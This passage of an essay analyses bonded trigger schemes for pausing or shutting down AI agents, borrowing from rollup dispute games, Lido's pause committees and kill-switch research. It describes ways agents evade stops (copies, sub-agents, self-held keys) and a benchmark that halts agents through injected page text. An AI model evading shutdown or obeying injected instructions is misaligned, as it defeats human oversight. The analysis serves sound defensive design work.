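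People can escape a bad record by opening a new account. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), which studies reputation in markets where AI agents have no lasting identity, therefore adds stakes and slashing. A safer rule for witnesses is to charge newcomers the full bond and give discounts only to those with a proven record, so a new account has no advantage. The system could also raise the bond for everyone after a rejected trigger against a particular agent. That would protect an operator from a campaign by many accounts, but the operator could file a few false triggers against its own agent to price out real witnesses.

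Reputation has a more basic problem when the threshold is as low as 4.6 percent, because most honest triggers will then be rejected. The witness whose triggers are right 8.3 percent of the time saves outsiders far more than it costs operators, yet the ratifiers reject eleven of every twelve triggers it makes. If its bond doubled after each rejection, it would soon have to stop. Ye and Steinhardt's agents were reporting conduct that a judge could check at once, so a rejected report was a stronger sign of carelessness or malice than it is here.

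A fair record would compare a witness's success rate with the 4.6 percent that the scheme requires. That comparison takes many triggers, because a witness who is right 8.3 percent of the time still has about a 5 percent chance of having 35 triggers in a row rejected. Even a long run of rejections is therefore weak evidence of bad faith. Discounts and rising bonds would suit permanent termination, where the evidence has to be strong and a rejected trigger is more suspicious. For a 24-hour stop, pooled money and sponsors are better ways to help a witness who cannot afford the bond.

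## What happens to the agent at the moment of the trigger

Once a witness posts the bond, the trigger takes effect before anyone judges the accusation. The effect can range from refusing one payment to deleting the agent, and someone other than the operator may carry it out. If the accusation turns out to be false, some effects are much harder to reverse than others.

### From one blocked action to deletion

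Feldgoise and colleagues sort kill switches by level, from the chips and power an AI system needs up to the software and network connections it acts through. The action at each level can be narrow or broad: a network company can block one internet address or cut the links between many, and a data center can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Broader actions tend to disrupt more bystanders. Before anyone orders a shutdown, Feldgoise and colleagues suggest asking where the incident is coming from, what the least disruptive way to halt it would be, who controls that switch, and how to verify that it worked.

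For a purchasing agent, the main options run from mild to severe as follows. The speeds are rough estimates for ordinary business software.

| Effect | Who can carry it out | Speed | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one action | The program that connects the agent to its tools, or the supplier receiving the order | Under a second | Yes, if the offer is still open |
| Freeze spending | Bank or payment company | Seconds to minutes | Yes, but a freeze does not recover money already sent |
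| Withdraw a tool | Operator, or the company that provides the tool | Seconds to an hour | Yes |
| Pause the agent | Operator or cloud host | Seconds to minutes | Yes, though it may have missed deadlines |
| Revoke its credentials and those of its sub-agents | Whoever issued them | Depends on how often others check them | Only by issuing new ones |
| Delete the agent | Operator or cloud host | Minutes, or longer if there are copies | Only from a backup |

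Credentials are the keys and passes that prove an agent is allowed to act. Sub-agents are helpers that take on parts of an agent's task. They are one reason pausing an agent may not be enough. Perez warns that a stop at one point can leave the activity running elsewhere.

A mild effect can also fail to stop the violation. Suppose the example agent is charging orders to firms that never authorized it. Freezing the operator's bank account would not stop the charges, because the agent is spending the firms' money. Withdrawing its ordering tool would stop them and still let the agent compare prices and answer messages.

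Deleting the agent at this stage is a bad choice because it requires much stronger evidence than most witnesses have and destroys records that both sides will need. Pausing the agent and preserving its memory protects outsiders just as well, provided the agent cannot interfere with the pause. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) mentions a platform that Nvidia launched in September 2026, which confines each agent to an isolated part of a machine. If the agent tries to leave, separate hardware can quarantine it.

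### Stopping in a safe order

Stopping a chemical plant abruptly is dangerous because many reactions give off heat. Pumps circulate cooling water, and a stirrer spreads the heat evenly. If the power fails, the pumps and the stirrer stop but the reaction continues. Temperature and pressure rise until a relief valve opens or the vessel bursts. A safe shutdown stops the flow of ingredients first, keeps the cooling on until the reaction dies down, and only then turns off the rest. Perez calls this a sequenced shutdown and contrasts it with the simple stop of an escalator.

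An agent halfway through linked transactions has a similar problem. Suppose the example agent is switching a shop to a new heater supplier. It has to cancel the standing order with the old supplier, buy 500 heaters from the new one, and then book a truck to collect them. If it halts after the cancellation, the shop has no heaters on order, and if it halts after the purchase, the shop has paid for heaters that nobody will collect.

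Software can make linked changes within a single database take effect together or not at all. Three separate companies don't share a database, so programmers usually write an undo step for each action, such as reinstating the standing order. Some actions, like paying a nonrefundable deposit, can't be undone, so a careful programmer puts those last.

A safe stop for the example agent would block new orders immediately, complete or cancel the open ones, and then pause the agent. Suppose this takes ten minutes and avoids $50,000 of damage from broken orders. If the violation is real and continues during those ten minutes, outsiders lose another $8,300. At that rate, a safe stop is cheaper than an abrupt one as long as it takes less than an hour, even when the violation is certain.

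The agent should not manage its own shutdown, because a misbehaving agent could use the ten minutes to place more orders or copy itself. A separate program should do it, using a list of open transactions and the steps to undo each one. Only the operator can prepare that list in advance. An operator that never supplied a shutdown plan would have little reason to complain about damage from an abrupt stop.

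The EU AI Act requires that people be able to bring high-risk systems to "a halt in a safe state", but Perez points out that the law doesn't define a safe state. For a purchasing agent, a workable definition would be that the agent can place no new orders and every earlier order is complete or canceled.

### Revoking an agent's authority

Blycha and colleagues propose a way to withdraw an agent's authority in many places at once. In their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a registry links each AI agent to a person or organization legally responsible for it, and all the agent's credentials derive from that entry. Before the agent acts, software checks the action against the agent's instructions, its contracts and the relevant law.

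Under AULA, the software can let an action through or refer it to a named person, who decides whether the agent may proceed. Two organizations can also agree that certain actions, such as payments above a set amount, need approval from both. The strongest measure is revocation, which Blycha and colleagues call a "legal kill switch". It ends the agent's authority and cancels every credential derived from it, including those the agent passed to sub-agents. Other organizations' software then rejects the agent and its sub-agents.

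A shutdown scheme could use the same degrees. After a trigger on weak evidence, a person might have to approve each of the example agent's orders. With stronger evidence, the registry could suspend the agent's credentials. Permanent revocation should wait for a ratifier, because a false trigger would otherwise cut off the agent and all its helpers from every supplier at once.

An agent may keep running after it loses its authority. AULA therefore records the time between the legal end of the agent's authority and when its software stops, which would help settle who pays for orders placed in between. The length of this gap depends on how often others check the registry. If suppliers check once an hour, a real violation by the example agent could cost outsiders up to $50,000 after revocation. Checking every five minutes would reduce this to about $4,200. Checking before every order would nearly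 close the gap, but trade would stop whenever the registry went offline.

AULA is still unproven in practice, and Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among their open questions. They also list participants outside the framework among its limitations. An unregistered agent has no entry to revoke, and a supplier that never checks the registry will keep serving an agent whose entry has been revoked.

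### Pauses that end by themselves

An ordinary pause lasts until someone lifts it, so an innocent agent can stay idle for weeks if the ratifier is slow. The system can instead store an end time for the pause. The agent resumes automatically at that time unless someone with the authority to extend the pause has done so.

Lido, a service that pools people's ether and stakes it with Ethereum validators, adopted such pauses in 2023. Holders of its LDO token vote on software changes, but a vote takes days, and a thief who finds a fault may need only minutes. Lido therefore created GateSeal, which let a committee suspend withdrawals immediately. Lido's *Emergency Brakes* lists six committee members, any three of whom could trigger it together.

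A committee that can block withdrawals is itself a danger, and Lido's *GateSeal* calls giving it that power without safeguards "utterly reckless". Each GateSeal let the committee pause withdrawals only once, for at most 14 days, and expired within a year even if unused. Voters could end the pause sooner. If a GateSeal had been reusable, a corrupt or hacked committee could have started a new pause whenever the last one ended.

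The pause had to be long enough for voters to act. It was six days at first and later 11, which Lido's *GateSeal Renewal for 2025-2026* explains as twice the time voters needed to react, plus one day. A pause could also be extended until voters lifted it, but only while Lido's voting system was in an unusual state, so the committee could not extend it on its own.

The committee practiced with a simulated emergency in June 2024, and all the signers responded. Lido's *CircuitBreaker*, an April 2026 proposal to replace GateSeal, reports that nobody had triggered GateSeal in three years. This record shows that a small, publicly identified committee can hold such a power without abusing it. It provides no evidence about strangers, because Lido never gave them that power.

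Lido had to build and vote on a new GateSeal every year, and a single use left other parts of the system unprotected. Four Pillars, a blockchain research firm, describes a committee that pauses two of eight programs and then needs to pause the other six. In May 2026, Lido's voters approved the replacement, CircuitBreaker, by 54 million tokens to none. A later vote gave its committee power over more programs, which suggests that the change has taken effect.

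CircuitBreaker is permanent, but the committee can pause each program only once without a new vote. The pause lasts 21 days, which allows for two five-day votes, a four-day waiting period and a week to analyze the problem. The committee also loses its authority if it doesn't signal at least once a year that it is still active, and only the voters can restore it.

On Lido's forum, contributors also discussed a button that anyone could press once a program had detected a broken rule, such as Lido owing more ether than it held. This would be much closer to a witness's trigger. One contributor objected that events outside the system could cause a failure without breaking any rule. Much of the harm an AI agent can do also breaks no such rule.

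### How expiry limits griefing

If the example agent's pause had no end time and the ratifier took a week, a false trigger would cost the operator $336,000. A 24-hour limit reduces that to $48,000. But review also takes 24 hours, so if the verdict came two hours late, the pause would end first, and a real violation could resume and cost outsiders $100,000.

Lido's rules suggest how much extra time to allow. A pause of twice the 24-hour review plus one day would last three days and cost the operator at most $144,000. CircuitBreaker sets the pause at one and a half times the longest expected voting process, which here would be 36 hours and cost at most $72,000. The shorter pause seems a better fit for the example agent. If the ratifier rejects the trigger on time, the operator still loses only $48,000. If the ratifier is late, the extra 12 hours cost the operator up to $24,000 but could prevent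 $600,000 in losses to outsiders.

If the only safeguard is that a pause expires, a griefer can file again when it does. Lido's committee could not repeat a pause because its pause button worked only once. A limit of one trigger per witness would be less effective because a griefer can open new accounts. A better rule would bar a second automatic pause based on the same facts, whoever files it.

A scheme could also limit the total time an agent spends paused without a ratifier's approval. With a limit of 48 hours a month, false triggers could cost the operator at most $96,000 a month, however many accounts the griefer had. But a dishonest operator could use up the limit with false triggers against its own agent, then commit a violation without risking another unapproved pause. Witnesses with strong new evidence should therefore be able to ask a ratifier for a quick exception.

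A short pause gives little protection when scarce goods sell out on the first morning, because even a one-hour pause might earn a competitor the full $10,000 assumed earlier. Stopping only the disputed activity helps more in this case. If the accusation concerns orders on one firm's account, blocking only that account leaves the agent free to buy the scarce goods with its operator's money.

### When the operator will not cooperate

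An operator that profits from a violation may ignore the trigger, so someone else must already have the power to act when a dispute starts. GateSeal worked only on programs that had already given it permission to pause them. CircuitBreaker also checks that the program reports being paused, and cancels the attempt if it doesn't. Similarly, an operator could be required to give a separate body control over an AI agent's credentials and spending before launch, and that body could test its control regularly.

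Without such an arrangement, a witness has to approach the companies that the agent depends on. According to Feldgoise and colleagues, if someone is misusing a commercial model, its provider could restrict that person's access or a network could block their address. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its developer's knowledge may require several broader measures, and the organizations that control them would have to coordinate. A bank or cloud host would hesitate to cut off a paying customer at a stranger's request, so it would probably need legal protection for acting on a valid trigger.

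### Can a website halt a visiting agent?

A website could try to stop an agent directly by displaying text that persuades it to quit. Language models can mistake text on a page for instructions, and attackers already use this weakness to hijack agents through prompt injection. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) tested whether the same weakness could be used to halt harmful agents. Its benchmark, KILLBENCH, gives agents 550 harmful requests on simulated websites, including requests to collect personal data, spread misinformation and look for security holes. Each agent finds the stopping text on the second page it visits.

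The tests covered Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and a version of Qwen 3.5 modified to remove its safety training. The texts were a direct command, a legal warning, a computer-generated string of characters, and a message that a learning program had chosen after many trials. Among agents that had not already refused the request, the program's message immediately halted 47 percent on average, the command 46 percent, the warning 23 percent and the string 4 percent.

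The rates behind these averages vary widely. The learned message halted 98 percent of runs by a version of Grok-4.3 that could also process images. Averaged over all four texts, the rate was 46 percent for GPT-5.2 and 9 percent for Gemma 4. When the agents were instructed to ignore stopping messages, even the learned message worked only 16 percent of the time. A malicious operator would probably give such instructions.

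The texts also halted innocent agents. Lee, Kim and Park gave GPT-5.2 another 250 harmless tasks, with these results:

| Text on the page | Harmful runs halted | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79% |
| Direct command | 53% | 0.8% |
| Legal warning | 32% | 1.6% |
| String of characters | 6% | 48% |
| Learned message | 50% | 22% |

The direct command stopped harmful agents most effectively, but it also stopped nearly all useful work. The string of characters disrupted harmless agents the least, mainly because it rarely stopped any agent. Halt rates would probably be lower in practice, because the experiment made sure that every agent that had not already refused would read the text. Each test also ran only once, and newer models may react differently.

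Griefers could abuse text of this kind. A competitor able to post a product review might halt every purchasing agent that read it, without paying a bond or proving anything. Operators therefore have a good reason to make their agents ignore such messages, and the same defense would protect the agents from hijacking. Lee, Kim and Park suggest replacing hidden text with an authenticated channel through which websites could give agents rules they must obey. Until that exists, a website can refuse the agent's requests. This protects the website whether or not the agent obeys, though the agent may carry on elsewhere.

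### Agents that hold their own keys

Some agents have no operator who could stop them. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes agents that run inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that even the machine's owner cannot inspect. The agent creates its secret keys there, and nobody else, including the person who launched it, can copy them or sign in its name. It earns money by trading or selling services, keeps the money in its own cryptocurrency wallet, and spends it on computing and storage.

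Much of Hu and Fangting's paper is deliberate fiction, including a technical standard dated 2035 that would require every such agent to have a human owner and an heir. But the basic technology exists. They describe Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024 whose agents have their own wallets, issue tokens to cover their costs and create successor agents. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining AI with cryptocurrency, but says researchers still need to work out which of these threats are realistic.

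Many of these "unstoppable" agents can still be stopped. A sealed chip hides the agent's secrets from the host, but the host can still switch off the machine. If the agent uses a commercial language model, the model's provider can refuse to serve it. The first measure fails if the agent has copies on other machines, and the second fails if the agent can run a model that anyone can download.

Hu and Fangting identify other ways to cut an agent off from the people and services around it. Companies that issue stablecoins, tokens designed to keep a steady value, can freeze the agent's holdings, though an agent that holds only ether can avoid this. Websites that connect users to the agent can remove it, and services that supply blockchain programs with outside information, such as prices, can stop serving it. The last resort is to change the blockchain itself, as Ethereum's users did in 2016,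 when they had to make a disputed change to the whole network to halt a single program.

An agent that runs out of money also stops, but anyone can revive it by sending it more money, even decades later. Its creator could do so anonymously. Freezing its money is therefore more like a pause of unknown length than a permanent shutdown.

A bonded scheme also works poorly for these agents, because there may be no operator's stake to fund the witness's reward and nobody to contest a false trigger. Suppliers and websites could refuse to deal with any agent that lacks a registered operator and a stake. The agent could still trade with anyone who ignored the rule, but it would have fewer ways to earn the money it needs to keep running.

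## How long others should have to object

Once an agent pauses, its operator and anyone else with relevant records need time to contest the accusation. Too little time leaves an innocent operator unable to defend itself, but a long process keeps its agent idle unnecessarily. Optimistic rollups have the most carefully designed rules for objections, and the largest hold billions of dollars, which gives thieves a strong incentive to look for flaws in those rules.

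### A rollup dispute, step by step

Suppose Alice wants to move her money from Arbitrum One, one of the largest rollups, back to Ethereum. About once an hour, a proposer posts a claim on Ethereum about the state of everyone's accounts on Arbitrum One and backs it with a bond. Ethereum cannot verify the claim, so it allows about seven days for objections, according to Arbitrum's documentation. The exact period is 6.4 days. Alice gets her money only after the claim becomes final.

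If the claim is false, a checker can post a rival claim with its own bond. The two sides agree on where the computation started but disagree about the result, so one of them states what it got halfway through. The disagreement is in the second half if the other side accepts that figure, and in the first half if it doesn't. Each round halves the disputed stretch, so 20 rounds reduce a million steps to one. Ethereum then carries out that step, and the side that was wrong about it loses its bond.

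One honest checker is enough, however many liars there are, because the computation has only one right answer and a checker who has run it correctly will win by answering truthfully in every round. But the checker needs money for bonds and fees, and an attacker could try to outbid the checker for space in Ethereum's blocks until time runs out. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) estimates that an attacker could gain about $10 billion by getting a false claim through on Arbitrum. If the attacker were willing to spend that much, the honest side would need at least $12 million in the paper's basic model.

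Disputes about AI agents seldom have this property. A witness can be right that a sales message was deceptive and still fail to convince the ratifier, and ten more honest witnesses might not help. Disputes do have the property when one record settles the matter. If a supplier accuses the example agent of using another firm's account, a signed permission from that firm would be enough to clear the agent.

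### Why rollups wait a week

The back-and-forth of a dispute takes only hours. Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues (2024), in *BoLD*, set the minimum length of the challenge period as

challenge period = longest time an attacker could block messages + time needed to make every move

One estimate is several hours for the moves and about a week for blocked messages. The week is included because validators with most of Ethereum's stake might ignore the honest side's messages until its time ran out.

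*Optimistic rollups, the challenge period and strong censorship attacks*, by the rollup-monitoring group L2BEAT, sketches how Ethereum's users might respond to a strong censorship attack. They would need a day to detect it and five days to agree on and install new software that penalized the validators responsible, which would leave the honest side one day to finish the dispute. One reader objected that Ethereum's disputed change of 2016 took nearly a month. The seven-day period therefore depends on a guess about how fast a large community can act in an emergency. L2BEAT estimates that about four and a half days would be enough if rollups guarded only against weaker forms of censorship.

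The same formula works for an AI agent. If the example agent's operator might be unreachable for 12 hours and then need four more to find its contracts, it should have 16 hours to reply. This should be a deadline, so an operator that produces a signed permission after one hour should get its agent back then, having lost $2,000 instead of $32,000. A rollup has to wait out the whole period because an unknown checker's objection may still be on its way, but when an agent is stopped, its operator is the obvious party to object.

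Many rollups also give each side in a dispute a clock that runs only on its turn, as in chess. This would suit stops too, because a competitor that files a false trigger gains by stalling. If the witness ran out of time before answering the operator's evidence, the trigger would fail and the agent would resume.

### Delay attacks

An attacker can also use a dispute procedure to delay a true result. In Arbitrum's original system, each participant could take part in only one dispute at a time. Alvarez and colleagues describe how a group of attackers could exploit this rule by having one member back a false claim while the rest back the true one. The one backing the false claim disputes each accomplice in turn before facing anyone honest, and each accomplice deliberately loses as slowly as the rules allow.

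A group with N bonds can cause a delay of roughly 2N challenge periods, so ten bonds could hold up everyone's withdrawals for about four months. Arbitrum therefore let only a small set of approved participants post and challenge claims.

The replacement, BoLD (Bounded Liquidity Delay), went live on 12 February 2025, according to The Block's *Offchain Labs releases Arbitrum BoLD protocol on mainnet for 'permissionless validation'* (2025). Participants now commit in advance to every intermediate result, not just the final one. An accomplice who backs the true claim can no longer lose by giving a false answer halfway, because that answer would not match the commitment. If one honest participant drops out, another can continue from the same point.

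The disputes also run side by side, so an attacker who posts more false claims loses more bonds without causing more delay. A dispute adds at most one challenge period to the usual one, for a total of about two weeks. Bankless' *Arbitrum's BoLD Journey Forward* describes an additional two-day grace period in which Arbitrum's Security Council, an emergency committee, can intervene.

Posting a claim on Arbitrum One requires a bond of 3,600 ETH, and taking a dispute to finer levels of detail requires further bonds of 555 and 79 ETH. Arbitrum based the main bond on the harm from delay. In October 2024 the rollup held about $3.4 billion. If everyone wanted to withdraw at once and could earn 5 percent a year elsewhere, an extra week's delay would cost them $3.27 million. At the price Arbitrum used, 3,600 ETH was worth about $9.2 million, so the griefing factor would be about 0.35.

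For the example agent, a rejected trigger with a $17,750 bond has a griefing factor of 2.7. Arbitrum can demand a much larger bond in proportion to the harm because an honest participant is sure to get it back. A witness whose triggers are right 8.3 percent of the time usually loses the bond, so a proportionally large bond would drive the witness away.

Large bonds also suit only large systems. Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ* explains why Nova, a smaller sister chain of Arbitrum One, still restricts challenges to approved parties. Nova held about $46 million, so bonds as large as Arbitrum One's would be a significant share of that, while smaller bonds would make delay attacks cheap. Arbitrum also declines to endorse open challenges on other chains that use BoLD with different settings.

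### What a shorter delay costs

Other designs accept more delay in exchange for smaller bonds. In Cartesi's tournament, for example, rival claims meet in pairs and the losers drop out, so the honest side fights only one opponent per round but may have to survive many rounds. *The Dave Fraud-Proof Algorithm*, which introduces a newer tournament called Dave, compares four designs under very large attacks, on the scale of a million ETH:

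| Design | Bond | Honest side's expenses, repaid later | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism's | 0.08 ETH | 1,000,000 ETH | 1 week |
| BoLD | 3,600 ETH | 150,000 ETH | 1 week |
| Cartesi's tournament | 1 ETH | 1 ETH | 20 weeks |
| Dave | 3 ETH | 7 ETH | 3 weeks |

Shoup, who helped design BoLD, disputes this comparison in *Fraud Proof Protocols*. Shoup argues that the comparison should have used a simpler version of BoLD with much lower costs, and that Dave's bond is too small. An attacker could use one 3 ETH bond to delay Dave's result by 1.75 days without blocking any messages. If everyone were trying to withdraw from Arbitrum One, that delay would cost users about 200 ETH in lost interest.

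When a reader asked about ordinary days, Shoup calculated that at the average rate of withdrawals in a recent week, the loss would be only about 1.4 ETH, less than the bond. But one customer had recently withdrawn 100,000 ETH at a time, and delaying such a withdrawal would cost about 24 ETH. The right bond therefore depends on when the attacker strikes. An agent operator's losses also vary, so a bond based on an average day would be too small on the morning of a sale. The operator could declare such days in advance to raise the bond, and accept a matching increase in its own stake, which would discourage it from declaring too many.

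### Optimism opens its disputes, closes them and reopens them

In June 2024, Optimism's main rollup, OP Mainnet, began letting anyone challenge its results. Before then, users had to trust its operators to report the results accurately. In August, the Optimism Foundation closed the system to outsiders again because audits had found flaws in the dispute software.

In *Upgrade Proposal #10*, Mofi describes the flaws for OP Labs, the company that develops the software. OP Labs rated two of them highly severe. One could have let an attacker defeat a true claim by submitting evidence that ran one block too far. The other might have let an attacker run their own code inside the program that settles disputes, though OP Labs thought this was infeasible. Nobody had exploited any of the flaws, but the foundation restricted claims to one trusted proposer while the engineers fixed them.

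The closure canceled every pending withdrawal, which hurt people who had done nothing wrong. A withdrawal started six days before the repair would take 13 days in all. OP Labs scheduled the repair and reopening for 11 September 2024, and L2BEAT's *Risk Analysis* now lists OP Mainnet as open to any proposer.

Mofi also proposed that if a future flaw is expensive to exploit, OP Labs should publish it immediately and cancel any dispute that tries to use it. If it is cheap to exploit, the foundation should close the system first and publish afterward. One participant in the discussion worried that frequent closures would leave users depending on a committee, which open disputes were supposed to prevent.

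A shutdown scheme for AI agents would need a similar emergency power, since a software fault might let anyone pause any agent for free. Operators should not hold that power, because they could use it to block true accusations. The scheme would also need a rule, set in advance, for agents that are already paused. Releasing them all would restart agents that were rightly paused, while holding them all until the fault is repaired would prolong wrongful pauses.

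### Few real disputes since 2025

Later changes to rollups have mostly been repairs too. Optimism's *Disclosing two fault proof system vulnerabilities* describes two more flaws that could have produced a wrong verdict. Nobody tried to exploit them. An attacker would have needed about 300 ETH in bonds, and Optimism could have canceled the dispute and kept the money. In April 2026 Optimism released another required update with security fixes for rollups that allow open challenges.

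BOB is a smaller rollup built on Optimism's software. According to L2BEAT's *BOB*, people had to settle one of its results by hand in December 2025 because of a software fault. On 16 September 2026, BOB went back to accepting claims and challenges only from approved parties. L2BEAT found that even disputes between approved parties no longer worked, because the program that settles them was too old to process BOB's current blocks. Each side's time limit also fell from three and a half days to 12 hours.

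Base has replaced the long exchange with a single step, in which a challenger submits a zero-knowledge proof. This is a short mathematical proof that a computation gives a certain result, and Ethereum can check it without redoing the computation. Anyone with the necessary equipment and access to such proofs can challenge. Even so, a challenger needs enough time to get its message onto Ethereum.

Genuine disputes, in which a checker catches a thief, seem to be very rare. In a reply to Shoup, one reader complained that the halving game is "really not happening". *AIP*, the proposal to adopt BoLD, says its backers did not expect challenges either, partly because dishonest challengers would lose all their money. The bonds may be deterring thieves, but with so few disputes, these systems have provided more evidence about software faults than about whether strangers will put up enough money when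 a real attack begins.

### The verifier's dilemma

Checkers earn less when fewer people cheat. If checking never pays, checkers leave and cheating becomes profitable again, a problem known as the verifier's dilemma. Landis (2023) modeled it formally in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* and concluded that the incentives in optimistic rollups do not produce the behavior their designers expect.

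A simple version shows why. Suppose checking an agent for a day costs c, catching a violation pays R, and the chance of a violation that day is x. Checking earns x × R − c on average, so it pays only if

x > c / R

If checking an agent for a day costs $100 and the reward for finding a violation is $370,000, people stop checking once violations fall below about one in 3,700 agent-days. Operators can then cheat with less risk of being caught, until violations are common enough to make checking profitable again. *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (2023) reaches a similar result for rollups. According to Arbitrum's summary, unless checkers are paid for checking, there is no stable outcome in which each side always behaves the same way.

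Bonds make the dilemma worse for AI agents, because witnesses also lose money on honest mistakes. The witness in the earlier example checks 10,000 agent-days, catches nine of ten violations and wrongly accuses about 100 innocent agents. With a $17,750 bond, a $370,000 reward and ratifiers who are always right, this witness makes about $156 per agent-day before the cost of checking. If the scheme deters half of the violations, the witness roughly breaks even. If it deters nine-tenths of them, the witness loses about $144 per agent-day, so a scheme that deters most violations could drive away the witnesses it relies on.

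The dilemma hardly affects objections to false triggers, since an operator losing $2,000 an hour has a strong reason to object. It matters less for victims who would check their own orders and accounts anyway. It matters most when many people each lose a little, such as when a sales agent cheats thousands of customers out of $5 each.

As one remedy, *Looking for Attention* (2025) proposes sending rollup checkers test questions at random times and fining anyone who fails to answer correctly and promptly. If the answer is a number that can be found only by redoing the computation, a correct answer also proves that the checker did the work. Arbitrum's documentation suggests that a future version of BoLD could pay checkers for passing such tests. Arbitrum's current plan rewards people for risking money, but not for checking when nothing is wrong. Proposers would earn interest of about 3 to 4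 percent on their bonds, and defenders would receive 1 percent of the bonds that attackers lose.

Another remedy is to plant errors deliberately. *Accountable Safety for Rollups* (2022) describes how Truebit, a system for checking outsourced computations, requires participants to occasionally post false results so that checkers have something to find.

A shutdown scheme could hide test violations among the records that witnesses examine. With ten tests per 10,000 agent-days and a $10,000 prize for each, a witness who catches 90 percent of them would earn $9 per agent-day. Operators could easily cover the prizes through a fee, since the example agent is worth $48,000 a day to its operator. The tests should use invented orders and decoy agents, because a planted violation that paused a real agent would cause the damage the scheme is meant to prevent.

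It is harder to prove that a witness has checked an AI agent's work than a rollup's. A witness could prove that it had processed an agent's log, but not that it had thought carefully about whether a sales message was deceptive. Planted violations test this judgment directly, as long as they resemble real ones.

### Stopping first or giving notice first

A scheme could tell the operator about an accusation and allow it an hour to reply before anything stops. If the accusation against the example agent is true, waiting an hour costs outsiders $50,000. If it is false, stopping for that hour costs the operator $2,000. Notice first is better only when

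p × 50,000 < (1 − p) × 2,000

which means that p, the chance of a violation, is below 3.8 percent. A longer notice period hardly changes this, because both costs grow by the hour. For a full 24 hours, the threshold is 4.6 percent, slightly higher because the violation ends after 20 hours.

The 3.8 percent threshold is well above the 0.2 percent for a pause that prevents the whole harm, because here somebody investigates during the hour either way, so the pause prevents only one hour of harm. A tip with a 1 percent chance of being right therefore justifies an investigation but not a pause during it. A trigger from the witness who is right 8.3 percent of the time justifies stopping the agent before the investigation.

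Giving notice before a shutdown becomes more attractive if an abrupt stop breaks unfinished orders. If this does $50,000 of damage and an innocent operator can always clear itself within the hour, notice is better up to a 51 percent chance of a violation. This is a strong argument for a safe shutdown plan, which avoids most of the damage and so makes it reasonable to stop the agent before hearing objections on much weaker evidence.

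A guilty operator could also use the hour's notice to destroy records or rush through more unauthorized orders. If a warned agent worked twice as fast, the hour would cost outsiders $100,000 and the threshold would fall to 2 percent. People who cheat on a rollup gain much less from a warning, because the transactions that prove the fraud are already on Ethereum. With an AI agent, an hour's notice could use up the only opportunity to intervene. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) cites an international assessment which found that people have fewer such opportunities when AI agents fail.

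A narrower stop often avoids the choice between shutting the agent down immediately and giving the operator notice first. If blocking orders on the disputed account costs the operator $100 an hour, blocking them is better than giving notice whenever the chance of a violation is above 0.2 percent. The agent could continue the rest of its work while the operator replied.

Rollups delay every withdrawal, even if no one has objected. This is reasonable because a week's delay costs users about a thousandth of their money, while a false claim could take all of it. The same reasoning applies to some actions of AI agents. For example, a large payment to a new supplier may be impossible to recover, but delaying it by an hour may cost almost nothing. Holding such payments briefly would give outsiders a chance to object without stopping the agent.

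### Repeated triggers

A competitor can imitate a delay attack by filing one false trigger after another. Ten 24-hour pauses cost the example agent's operator $480,000. If the ratifiers reject every trigger and the bond stays at $17,750, the competitor loses only $177,500.

Doubling the bond after each rejected trigger changes this quickly. The competitor has lost more than the operator by the fourth trigger, and ten cost it about $18.2 million. Shoup describes a gentler rule for rollups, in which the second claim needs twice the basic bond, the third needs three times as much, and so on. The table compares the attacker's total losses:

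| False triggers | Operator's loss | Fixed bond | Bond rises by $17,750 each time | Bond doubles each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $48,000 | $17,750 | $17,750 | $17,750 |
| 3 | $144,000 | $53,250 | $106,500 | $124,250 |
| 5 | $240,000 | $88,750 | $266,250 | $550,250 |
| 10 | $480,000 | $177,500 | $976,250 | $18.2 million |

These increases work only if the scheme can link filings to the party behind them. If it doubles the bond for each witness separately, the competitor can file through ten new accounts and pay the basic bond each time, for a total of $177,500. Checking identities would make this harder, but the competitor could still recruit ten people.

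Tying the bond to the agent stops an attacker from avoiding higher bonds by opening new accounts, because the bond rises for whoever files next. But honest witnesses must then post the higher bond too. If the bond doubles after each rejected trigger, it reaches $142,000 after three. With a $370,000 reward, filing then pays only if the witness is at least 28 percent sure of success, compared with 4.6 percent at the start. Bringing that threshold back to 4.6 percent would require a reward of about $3 million, three times the harm from the violation. After ten rejected triggers, the next witness would have to post $18.2 million.

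An operator that priced out witnesses by arranging three false triggers against its own agent would pay $124,250 in bonds, plus whatever business it lost during the pauses. If the scheme gave forfeited bonds to the accused, the operator would get that money back. L2BEAT points out the same weakness in BOB's rules, under which the winner takes the loser's whole stake, so one person taking both sides of a dispute loses nothing. Arbitrum sends almost all the attackers' bonds to a common treasury. A shutdown scheme should do the same and pay innocent operators only for losses they can prove.

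Shoup's gentler increase is a better compromise for AI agents. After three rejected triggers, the bond would be $71,000, and a witness would need to be about 16 percent sure to post it. That would still deter a witness who is right 8.3 percent of the time, so the increase should apply only to triggers that rely on evidence the ratifiers have already rejected, and it should expire after a month or so. A witness with new evidence would pay the basic bond. The monthly limit on unapproved pauses would contain the damage from an attacker who kept inventing new evidence.

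Simultaneous triggers need a different rule, because fifty accusations in one morning could overwhelm a small operator even if each was easy to answer. *BATTLE for Bitcoin* handles many challengers in rounds, using the rewards from one round to pay for the bonds in the next. The number of disputes roughly doubles each round, so an honest party could face 100 challengers in about seven rounds. An AI agent's operator cannot leave the agent idle that long. As in BoLD, simultaneous triggers should share one pause, and a single reply should answer all those that make the same accusation.

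Grouping accusations also lets an operator's accomplice file a true accusation with poor evidence and lose on purpose, as in the attack on Arbitrum's original system. Later witnesses could then no longer get an automatic pause on the same facts. Letting other witnesses join the trigger with their own evidence would help prevent this, as long as one of them can take over if the original witness gives up.

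## Who confirms or rejects a stop

After the witness and the operator present their evidence, a ratifier decides whether the stop was right. The agent usually stays idle in the meantime, so a slow ratifier can do as much damage as an inaccurate one. For the witness with nine true triggers and about 100 false ones, three-day verdicts would raise the cost of the false stops from $4.8 million to $14.4 million, which is more than the $9 million that the true triggers save.

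### Five kinds of ratifier

The speeds and costs in this table are rough estimates:

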